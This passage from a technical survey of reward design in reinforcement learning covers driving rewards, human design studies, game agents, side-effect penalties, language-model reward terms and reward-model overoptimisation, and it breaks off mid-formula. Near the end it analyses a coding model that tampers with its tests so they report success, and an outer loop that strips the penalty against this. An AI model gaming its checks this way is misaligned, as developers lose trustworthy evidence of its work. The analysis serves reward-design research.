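For each crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) full trips and half of another. The distance it drives per collision is therefore K = L × (p/(1 − p) + 1/2), and solving for c gives

c = (S/L) × K

To set the penalty for a collision, the designers need to choose the distance between collisions at which driving is no better than leaving the car parked, then multiply it by the points earned per kilometre. If a 10-kilometre trip earns 8 points, a penalty of 10 makes driving worthwhile for any car that averages more than 12.5 kilometres between collisions. Raising that distance to 500,000 kilometres requires a penalty of 400,000. If the training software clips each reward to between −1 and 1, however, a collision subtracts only 1 point.

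Published reward functions contain similar trade-offs. One on Knox's slides, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, gives (v − 40)/40 at each step, where v is a speed between 40 and 80 kilometres per hour, and subtracts 10 for a collision. Each step at top speed earns 1, so ten such steps offset the penalty for a crash.

### Checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them in detail, often by writing to their authors. Nine of the 10 rewards could be used to compare a parked car with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of these gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Even the most risk-averse of the nine would give a higher return for driving than for parking if the policy crashed 2,000 times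 as often as the review's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

A realistic collision penalty might prevent learning, because an untrained car crashes constantly and could find that standing still is best and never improve. The review suggests beginning with a reasonably good policy, or starting the collision weight low and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The low weight then only helps the car learn, and the designers judge the final policy by the true weight.

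The comparison with a parked car is one of eight checks in the review. Failing any of the first four in the table indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a manner of driving instead of a result, and nobody has shown that it is harmless |
| Order of preference | A behaviour that people agree is worse has a higher return |
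| Risk tolerance | The reward favours gambles that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | Trained policies show a bad habit that raises their return |
| Missing features | The formula omits an outcome that people care about |
| Redundant features | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward to improve a particular agent's performance |
| Incomplete description | A publication omits the reward, discount factor, length of a time step or conditions for ending an episode |

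At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes, which would discourage it from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. For the eight shaped rewards that the review studied in detail, no publication explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward or gave any guarantee about the optimal policy. One research team reported that its car failed to take the best line through the track because the reward kept it near the centre.

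Some of these checks are hard to carry out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that nobody can verify by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour somewhere in a domain as complex as driving, and calls for automatic validation. The parked-car comparison avoids part of this problem because it needs only two imagined trips and some arithmetic. It can prove that a reward is faulty, but passing it is only weak evidence that the reward is sound.

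### Trial and error in a small world

Booth's group also ran a controlled study of reward design. The group gave 30 people, mostly doctoral students, an hour each to train an agent in a grid world called Hungry Thirsty. All of them had training or research experience in reinforcement learning. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

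Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct reward, 1 point for each step without hunger, was available from the start. All of the algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards.

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing a nearly optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's score with that of the best policy for the real task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards encoded the task successfully. Only 47 per cent did when food and water were in opposite corners, even though the grid had at most 36 cells.

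Most participants set the values by asking how good each state was on its own. One assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. With these values, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking is sensible. In a four-by-four grid with the corners nine steps apart, the walk to the food earns 2.7 if the agent doesn't become thirsty on the way, and the thirsty walk back earns −9. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step. The agent would have to eat about 17 times in a row to make the trip worthwhile, but it becomes thirsty after 10 steps on average. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

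The researchers also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward to one algorithm so closely that it works worse with others. They used three standard algorithms to test every reward from the 22 participants who had tried several and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. For 15 of these participants (68 per cent), an abandoned reward did substantially better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. The threshold for a substantial difference was fairly low, at 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four extra steps without hunger per episode, but some gaps were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

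Larger experiments without participants supported the same conclusion. Booth's group ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did the real task, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. How well a reward works in one training run may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works in the next, at least in this domain. All of these results come from one small domain where the correct score is known, and designers of larger systems usually don't have such a score.

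### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

Training an agent to test every revision is slow, and it encourages overfitting. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training. A person ranks some example behaviours, the designer computes the return that the reward gives each one, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far the two orders agree:

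σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. A person would probably rather stay parked than accept a 10 per cent risk of a crash. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs. The person and the reward agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Because each pair counts equally, a reader can't tell from the coefficient that the disagreement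 is about a serious danger.

Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Under that condition, designers can add a shaping term to speed up learning without affecting the check.

In a study with 11 practitioners, participants repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Given only the rewards and the ranked examples, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. Showing them the coefficient raised this to 93 per cent, and adding a chart of the two rankings raised it to 95 per cent. Reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. The test was easier than real design work, since participants only chose between finished rewards. Muslimani and colleagues also generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own score and did not count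 the time a real expert would need to produce one.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags, to match one researcher's preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the designers had seen the coefficient and in 20 per cent when they hadn't. Both averages are very uncertain because one group had only six people and the other five. Designers who saw the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, which led the researchers to try learning rewards automatically from human comparisons.

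### Hand-written terms in games

Hand-written rewards have produced very capable agents in large projects when designers also had a separate measure of success. OpenAI Five, which learned to play the team strategy game *Dota 2*, beat the world champions in April 2019. A match can last most of an hour, so a reward for winning alone would come very late. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a reward that gave 5 points for a win and smaller amounts for events that players generally consider good, such as gaining resources and destroying buildings. The designers modelled this reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but it lacked that method's guarantee.

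They then adjusted the points in several ways. Subtracting the opposing team's average reward made the game zero-sum, so a team also gained when it prevented the other side from scoring. Multiplying rewards by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play offset the larger amounts that stronger heroes collect late in a match. Finally, a weight called team spirit, τ, determined how much of its reward each hero shared:

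hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 point and its teammates earn nothing, it keeps 0.76 at τ = 0.3 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 0.8, it keeps 0.36 and each teammate receives 0.16. A low τ makes it easier for a hero to learn which of its own actions earned points, while a high τ encourages cooperation. The designers began the main training run with τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1. OpenAI also reports making the agent value distant rewards more by raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one run, which increased the half-life of a future reward from 46 seconds to five minutes.

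The designers used these terms mainly to speed up learning, since they judged the agent by its ability to win. They had no proof that the best policy under the shaped reward was also the best at winning, but matches against strong opponents would have exposed a serious mismatch.

Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent from Sony, was trained with some reward terms that sped up learning and others that changed what it was trained to do. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, gave it points for progress around the track and penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing traction. It learned to get around the track within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in a reference set. Removing the penalty for leaving the track made its laps slower and less clean.

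The agent did not learn to race from a progress reward alone, because it could follow a fast opponent and collect points without risking a collision. The designers added a reward proportional to the ground it gained on nearby cars, with an equal penalty for ground it lost. The penalty kept the agent from increasing its total reward by repeatedly falling back and catching up.

Sportsmanship was harder to encode. Human stewards decide who deserves a penalty for a collision, and their rules are ambiguous and depend on context. The designers tried to assign blame by formula, but stewards and test drivers found that the agent drove more aggressively as the formula became more accurate. The designers eventually penalised every collision, whoever was at fault, and added further penalties for collisions likely to be unacceptable. This gave the agent a reason to keep its distance, because it lost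 points even for collisions that weren't its fault. Removing parts of this penalty made the agent notably more aggressive.

The penalty changed the training objective because the designers did not want a faster but dirtier driver. In October 2021, Sophy's cars outscored four of the world's best players 104 points to 52. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) later reported champion-level racing in the same game series by an agent that drives from images.

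### Penalties for side effects

Collisions were an obvious harm for a racing team to penalise, but other harms are easy to overlook. A robot that earns points for carrying a box across a room has no incentive to avoid breaking a vase unless someone thought to penalise that. One remedy is to penalise the agent's impact on its surroundings in general, though Knox's group cautions that this approach may share the problems of reward shaping.

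Two well-known formulas date from 2018 to 2020. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, charges the agent for making states harder to reach. Let reach(x, s) be 1 if the world is already in state s, smaller the more steps it takes to get there from x, and 0 if that is impossible. The penalty is

d = (1/N) Σₛ max(0, reach(x₀, s) − reach(x, s))

where N is the number of states, x is the current state and x₀ is a baseline, the state used for comparison. The agent trains on R − βd. Suppose breaking a vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach and has no other effect on reachability, so that d is close to 0.5. If breaking it also saves two steps that cost 1 point each, β has to exceed 4 before the agent will walk around the vase.

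The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If x₀ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. In one test, the agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before it could reach a person who was about to eat it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent could earn its reward for rescuing a vase from a belt and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase also breaks in the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both faults in these small grid worlds.

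Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designers choose some auxiliary rewards, which may be random, and learn a value Qᵢ for each:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/c) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, λ sets the strength of the penalty and c adjusts its scale. The formula counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. If an action lowers one auxiliary value from 10 to 7 and raises another from 6 to 9, the sum is 6, even though the two values still total 16. After tests in small grids, Turner and others tried the method in 2020 in larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single random auxiliary reward, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead.

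Both penalties deliberately change the target, and both need a definition of "doing nothing". For a car on a motorway, letting go of the wheel is a poor baseline. Designers can substitute a safe default such as pulling over, but then they have to specify safe behaviour by hand, which is part of the work the penalty was meant to avoid. Delayed harm is another difficulty, because a vase dropped from a balcony is still intact one step later. The usual response is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, which requires a good model of the world. Stuart Armstrong raised a deeper objection, that the agent might build a second agent to act on its behalf while keeping its own measured abilities unchanged. Increasing λ doesn't solve this, since there would be little measured impact to penalise.

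### Format, language and length in reasoning models

Hand-written terms became prominent in language-model training in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained an earlier version, R1-Zero, on the equally weighted sum of two terms. The accuracy term checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran tests on a program. The format term rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between markers that separated it from the answer. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training.

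R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency term, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. If a correct answer earns 1 for accuracy and 60 per cent of its reasoning is in the target language, the two terms total 1.6. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in that language earns only 1. The term therefore rewarded staying in one language, but a wrong answer could not score higher than a correct one. The term changed the training target and slightly reduced measured performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read. The accuracy term defined the task, while the format term made answers easier to separate from the reasoning and also fixed part of how the finished model would write.

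The cost of a length penalty depends on its design. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published a formula for its model Kimi k1.5 in the same month. Among several answers to one problem, each answer receives

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

if it is correct, and the smaller of λ and 0 if it is wrong. With correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, the terms are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives 0, so the model gains no bonus for failing quickly. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early in training, and therefore began without it and introduced it later. This term changes the target from correct answers to correct and short ones.

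ThinkPrune's tightening token limit, also from 2025, halved the length of a small model's reasoning on a set of competition mathematics problems and lowered its accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

A length penalty that applies only near the maximum length can help a model learn. DAPO, a training method that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in March 2025, applied no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then increased it steadily to 1 point at 20,480. Previously, an answer that ran over the limit had received a failing grade even if its reasoning was sound, which gave the model a misleading signal. Adding the gradual penalty raised accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 38 to 41 per cent. DAPO's changes were added one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

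## Reward terms learned from data or written by a model

Researchers have automated parts of the trial and error of writing rewards by hand. A program can propose the terms, learn them from examples or tune their weights, but it needs a way to tell good terms from bad ones. Some methods use the task reward R, and others rely on the judgement of a designer or another model.

### Searching for the reward that teaches best

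Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approached the problem through evolution. Only offspring count in natural selection, yet animals find food, warmth and exploration rewarding in themselves. The optimal reward problem asks which reward an agent should learn from if its designer will judge it by something else, called its fitness:

r* = argmax over r of E[fitness(h)]

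Here h is the whole history of an agent that spends its life learning from reward r, in an environment drawn at random from some set. The agent tries to maximise r, while an outer search compares different choices of r by the fitness that the resulting agents achieve, which plays the role of R.

The fitness measure is itself one possible r, so the best r can never do worse than it on average. It can do better because a real agent has a limited lifetime and an imperfect learning method. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) likewise argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the designer of a limited artificial agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

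The first tests included the Hungry Thirsty grid world, which Booth's group later used to study human designers. Fitness rose by 1 for each step without hunger. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of the four reward values on agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best combination gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so a hungry agent lost a further 0.04 if it was also thirsty, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. All the rewards that beat the best one ignoring thirst had a penalty of this kind. But some rewards penalized thirst so heavily that the agent neglected to eat, a mistake that one of Booth's participants also made.

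In a second experiment from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put food in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could raise fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 just after it opened a box. The agent therefore played with the empty boxes, learned the way to each, and was ready when the food appeared. Agents trained on the best reward that tracked only eating tended to stay beside a single box.

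The search was nearly exhaustive and had to simulate many lifetimes for each candidate. That is feasible for a handful of reward values in a small grid, but not for a reward computed by a neural network.

### Adjusting the term by gradient

Later methods adjust the shaping term while the agent learns. Sorg's method worked for agents that plan by looking ahead in a model of their environment. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that are themselves learning. A network with parameters η computes the shaping term F, and a policy has parameters θ. If J(X) is the expected return under reward X, each round makes two updates:

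θ′ = θ + α ∇θ J(R + λF)

η′ = η + β ∇η J(R), where ∇η J(R) = ∇θ′ J(R) × ∇η θ′

The program updates the policy towards higher shaped reward. It then calculates how a small change in η would have altered that update, and how the altered policy would have scored on R alone. It changes η in the direction that would have raised that score.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps for each setting, and on several simulated robots. Performance improved in most of them. The Atari comparison somewhat favours the new method, because they searched over its extra settings and reported the best results, while the ordinary learner kept its standard settings.

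Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping term that a person has already written, and learn how far to trust it in each situation. They multiply F by a weight z(s, a), which the outer level chooses:

maximise over z: J(R) for the policy π_z

where π_z is the policy that maximises J(R + zF)

Suppose an agent chooses between a right action, which earns R = 1, and a wrong one, which earns 0, and a designer has mistakenly added a bonus of F = 1 for the wrong action. With z = 1, both actions earn 1, so the agent learns nothing. Lowering z would make the next update favour the right action and so raise R, so the outer gradient pushes z down. It keeps pushing z down past 0, and at z = −1 the bonus becomes a penalty for the wrong action. If the agent starts by choosing at random and takes one step of size 1 on a standard softmax policy, its probability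 of choosing the right action rises from 50 to 62 per cent without shaping (z = 0), and to 73 per cent with z = −1.

Hu and colleagues report this kind of reversal in experiments with a pole balanced on a cart and with simulated robots. Their algorithms made full use of helpful terms, ignored unhelpful ones and sometimes turned harmful terms into useful ones.

Computing the exact gradient would require training a policy to completion for every small change in z, so the simplest approximations account for only one update and can miss later effects. A reward that keeps changing can also destabilize the learner, and Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of change and the learner's stability as unresolved. The outer level learns only from R. If the agent never earns any R, the estimated gradient for η is zero and there is no signal for improving the shaping term, even though sparse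 rewards are the usual reason for shaping. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), a doctoral thesis, addresses this by combining a self-designed reward with exploration bonuses, which keep the agent searching until it finds some reward.

### Rewards from a teacher who knows the task

The outer-level problem is easier if someone already has a good policy. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) considers a teacher who knows R and a target policy, and designs rewards to bring a learner to that policy quickly. The teacher could use the target policy's values as a potential, but the resulting reward might have a different number for every state. The paper instead seeks rewards simple enough for a person to read, partly because the learner may be a person, such as a student playing an educational game.

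The teacher therefore searches among rewards of a simple form for the one that scores highest on a measure of informativeness. For each state s and action a, the measure multiplies

π(a | s) × [A(s, a) − average A] × [R′(s, a) − average R′]

and averages the result over what the learner currently does, giving more weight to states that the target policy visits often. A is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse it is than what the target policy would do, and R′ is the reward under design. Both averages are over the learner's present choices. The score is high when R′ ranks actions as the teacher does in states where the learner is still undecided.

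For example, suppose going left earns 2 less in the long run than going right, and R′ gives 1 for right and 0 for left. Before the weighting by visits, the state contributes 0.25 if the learner chooses at random, but only about 0.0004 if it already goes right 99 per cent of the time. The teacher can then use the reward elsewhere. A separate constraint keeps an optimal target policy optimal by requiring each wrong action to lose at least as much return under R′ as under R.

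Devidze and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms and on a corridor where the agent had to collect a key before reaching the goal. In the first task, the reward for each action had to be the same throughout each of nine blocks of cells. With these rewards, learners reached good performance much faster than with R alone or with rewards that ignored their progress, especially when the learners started with different bad policies. The tasks were small, and the target policy was the optimal one, which a designer of a new system wouldn't normally have. If the teacher's policy is poor, its advantages are a poor guide for the learner.

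### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods take R as given. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. Designers test a reward in the environments they have in mind, so it gives some information about good behaviour there but may give very little about good behaviour in other environments.

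In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold, preferably along dirt paths rather than over grass. The training map has no lava, so the designer doesn't think of it and the written reward gives it no weight. If the robot later encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it gets no penalty for crossing.

Let w̃ be the written weights for the features of the terrain, w the intended weights and M̃ the training environment. Bayes' rule gives

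P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w)

P(w) is the robot's belief before seeing the written reward. The other factor is a model of the designer:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × return under w of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

The designer is more likely to write a reward if, in the training environment, it leads to behaviour that is good by the intended standard. A larger β means a more reliable designer.

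Suppose the gold is worth 10 and the training map has two routes to it, one through six cells of dirt, with a penalty of 1 each, and one through three cells of grass. Under the written reward, the robot takes the dirt route, for a return of 4. If the designer intends a penalty of 3 per grass cell, the grass route returns 1, and the written reward makes sense. If the intended penalty is only 1, the grass route returns 7, and the designer has made a mistake. With β = 1, equal prior beliefs and two possible written rewards, one for each route, the robot becomes 95 per cent confident that the intended grass penalty is 3.

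No route on the training map crosses lava, so the returns in the formula don't depend on lava's reward, and the robot's belief about that reward doesn't change.

The robot then has to act under this uncertainty. It draws some sample weights w₁, w₂ and so on from its beliefs, and picks the plan whose worst result is best:

plan = argmax over ξ of minᵢ (return of ξ under wᵢ)

Suppose a new map has the same dirt route and a shortcut over two cells of lava, and a lava cell is worth −5, 0 or 5 depending on the sample. The shortcut then returns 0, 10 or 20, while the dirt route always returns 4. A robot that averaged over the samples would expect 10 from the shortcut and take it. The risk-averse robot compares the worst cases, 0 for the shortcut and 4 for the dirt route, and takes the dirt route.

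Hadfield-Menell's group tested the method in small grid worlds, including some where the robot received noisy readings instead of terrain labels. Robots using the method entered the lava much less often than robots that maximized the written reward as given.

A cautious robot treats a harmless new surface the same way as lava, so it may take a long detour around a freshly painted road. If every route contains something unfamiliar, comparing their worst cases may be a poor way to choose between them. The robot must also be able to detect that lava is different from what it saw in training. The likelihood is hard to compute because it involves a sum over all the rewards the designer might have written, each of which produces its own behaviour. This sum has to be approximated even in small worlds, and for a large neural network each term would require a training run.

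### Reward code written by a language model

A language model can write the reward itself. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task in words, and asked for a reward function as a Python program. Eureka then repeats a loop:

1. The model writes 16 candidate programs.
2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each one.
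3. A fixed task metric, such as how far the robot ran, scores the policies.
4. The model receives the best program with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

The record helps the model find faults. A term that stays flat throughout training gives the policy nothing to learn from, and a term much larger than the others may be keeping them from influencing the policy. The model can then rescale, rewrite or drop the term.

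This has the same structure as the optimal reward problem. The task metric serves as the fitness function, and candidate reward programs come from a language model instead of an exhaustive search or a gradient. The program replaces R instead of adding to it, although it usually contains the kind of progress terms a person would write for shaping.

Across 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards did better than human-written ones on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The human rewards came from the researchers who had built the benchmark tasks. Many of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with these, so the model wasn't simply reproducing familiar formulas. But Eureka used 80 training runs, in five rounds of 16 programs, and judged them all by the same metric as the final comparison. The result shows that a language model combined with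 a large automated search can outdo an expert's published reward, but not that the model's first draft would, or that experts with the same search budget would do worse than Eureka.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) summarises a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues of several ways to get rewards from language models. Reward code matched the true task better than scores based on the similarity between a situation and a description of the goal, but it was limited by the need for a useful symbolic description of the environment. For example, a simulator can report a door's angle as a number, whereas a camera supplies only pixels. Reward models trained on a language model's preferences did best in that comparison, though they were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

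Many tasks also have no reliable metric for the loop to use. In REvolve (Hazra et al., 2025), people instead compare videos of the trained policies, and their choices determine which reward programs are kept and used to create new ones. Its tests included simulated driving, where good behaviour is easier to recognise than to write down. The method therefore depends on what viewers can see, and they can't reject a policy for a fault that the video doesn't show.

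### Potentials learned from other tasks and from images

A learned term is less dangerous if it enters the reward as a potential, because of the invariance theorem. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, estimate the ideal potential, the value of each state under the optimal policy, from related tasks, such as many mazes with different layouts. They look for parameters ψ that minimise

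E over tasks i of ‖Φ(s; ψ) − Vᵢ*(s)‖²

where Vᵢ* is the optimal value in task i. Since those values are unknown, the program lets a copy of its network learn briefly on each task and moves the shared parameters towards the results. On a new task the network supplies a potential from the start, and can go on adapting while the agent learns. The tasks need the same kind of states but not the same actions. Zou and colleagues report markedly faster learning, including after a change of learning algorithm. If a new task is unlike the earlier ones, the potential will be a bad first guess.

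Müller and Kudenko need no earlier tasks. They show pairs of images from the agent's own experience to a vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, and ask which is closer to a goal described in a sentence. A network learns a score for each image from these preferences, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the score becomes a potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 × sigmoid(score(s)), or 0 if s ends the episode

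The sigmoid keeps the potential between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1, so the total reward for that move is positive even after subtracting the potential of the state the agent leaves. As new preferences arrive, the program retrains the network and recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored moves.

The tests used a simulated robot arm that had to press a button or open a window, a drawer or a door, and a second robot that had to operate a microwave, a light switch and a burner in a cluttered kitchen. The vision-language models were small, with 16 billion and 8 billion parameters. They chose the correct image 48 to 59 per cent of the time on the four arm tasks and 60 to 75 per cent of the time in the kitchen. Always choosing the same image would have been correct 49.5 per cent of the time. On the arm tasks, one model chose whichever image came second at least 80 per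 cent of the time.

Even so, the potential sped up learning on every task compared with the task reward alone, though only slightly for the drawer and the door, where the labels were no better than chance. On the button task it also beat a detailed human-written reward. Müller and Kudenko compared the potential with an existing method that adds the learned score directly to the task reward. That method helped with the window and the microwave but hindered learning on the button, the burner and the light switch.

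The same bad scores do much more harm when they are added directly to the reward, as the four-cell corridor shows. Suppose a model gets the order backwards and scores cells 1, 2 and 3 at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with 0 for the charger in cell 4. If the reward for each step is the score of the cell where the robot arrives, plus the task reward of 1 at the charger, then with γ = 0.9 the walk from cell 1 to the charger returns 1.68. Bumping against the wall in cell 1 forever returns 9, so the best policy is to stay there.

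| Use of the backwards scores | Return, walk to the charger | Return, stay in cell 1 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0 | Walk |
| Added as a reward | 1.68 | 9 | Stay |
| Used as a potential | −0.09 | −0.9 | Walk |

Using the scores as a potential lowers both returns by 0.9, the potential of the starting cell, so walking is still better by 0.81. However, the robot takes longer to learn this. Its first step to the right earns −0.36, while bumping into the wall earns −0.09, so the shaping favors bumping into the wall until the robot has reached the charger and propagated that reward back to its first step.

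Müller and Kudenko tested this case on the door task by replacing the model with an artificial judge of fixed accuracy. When every label was wrong, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than with the task reward alone, but they still learned to open the door. They did better over training as a whole, perhaps because the potential happened to make them explore more. More accurate labels clearly improved results once accuracy reached 60 per cent.

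Slower learning can still mean failure when training time is fixed. Some runs without shaping never reached the goal, and learning in the kitchen environment was slower and less reliable even with the potential function.

### What each method takes to be correct

Automating the design of a reward term still leaves something that the program cannot question.

| Method | Taken as correct | Effect if it is wrong |
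|---|---|---|
| Two-level optimisation | R | The agent learns the wrong task faster |
| Teacher-designed reward | R and the teacher's policy | The reward leads the learner towards the teacher's mistakes |
| Inverse reward design | The designer's judgement that the written reward works in training | The robot infers that a fault in training was intended |
| Reward code | The task metric, or people's comparisons of the results | The search keeps programs that exploit the metric or mislead the viewers |
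| Learned potential | R, but not the model that judges the images | An error in R changes the best policy; an error in the judgements slows learning |

If an outer loop takes R as correct, it can remove a penalty that developers added to stop cheating. Suppose a coding model can tamper with its tests, and R is 1 whenever the tests report success. Honest work passes 60 per cent of the time and tampering always passes. The developers add a penalty of 1 for tampering and let an outer loop choose its weight z, as in Hu's method. At z = 1, tampering earns a total of 0 after the penalty, so the model learns to work honestly and gets an average R of 0.6. At z = 0, it learns to tamper and gets an R of 1. The outer loop therefore prefers z = 0, which removes the penalty. It may even make z negative, since a bonus for tampering would make the model learn to tamper sooner.

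A better optimiser would reach the same result more reliably, because R lacks the information needed to avoid it. A second team might use the same tests and the same model to find holes in its test suite, so it wants the model to tamper. Each rollout earns the same R for both teams, so any procedure that uses only R must give them the same shaping term, even though the first team doesn't want tampering. Telling the two cases apart would require evidence from outside R, such as a person reading the programs or a second set of tests that the model can't reach.

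Inverse reward design allows the written reward to be wrong, but only about situations missing from training. If the coding model could tamper with its tests during training, the written reward would produce tampering there. The formula assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in training, so it would treat the tampering as evidence that the developers wanted it.

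## Adjusting a reward model's score when training language models

Even when a reward model's score is the best available measure of an answer's quality, developers know it is partly wrong, so they often adjust it before training on it. They may subtract penalties, bound it, combine it with other signals, or change which parts of an answer receive it.

### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

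A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to people's comparisons by increasing the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability for each pair:

log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Training on each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(r(better) − r(worse)). The strength is 0.5 if the scores are equal, 0.05 if the better answer leads by 3 points, and 0.73 if it trails by 1. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence.

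The data record which answer was preferred, but not why. If the preferred answer was usually the longer one, a reward model can fit the data better by giving long answers higher scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls this reward misgeneralisation. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on such scores.) Reward models also make many ordinary mistakes. The one used in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) picked the preferred answer in only about 70 per cent of test pairs.

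Training on the score amplifies these errors. Suppose a language model could write ten equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on them range from −1 to 1. The answer that the reward model overrates most gets the highest score, so training makes that answer more likely. As the language model changes, its answers also become less like the ones people compared, which makes the scores less reliable.

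Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the overall effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, fitted smaller reward models to its choices, and trained language models on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

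d(a − b log d)

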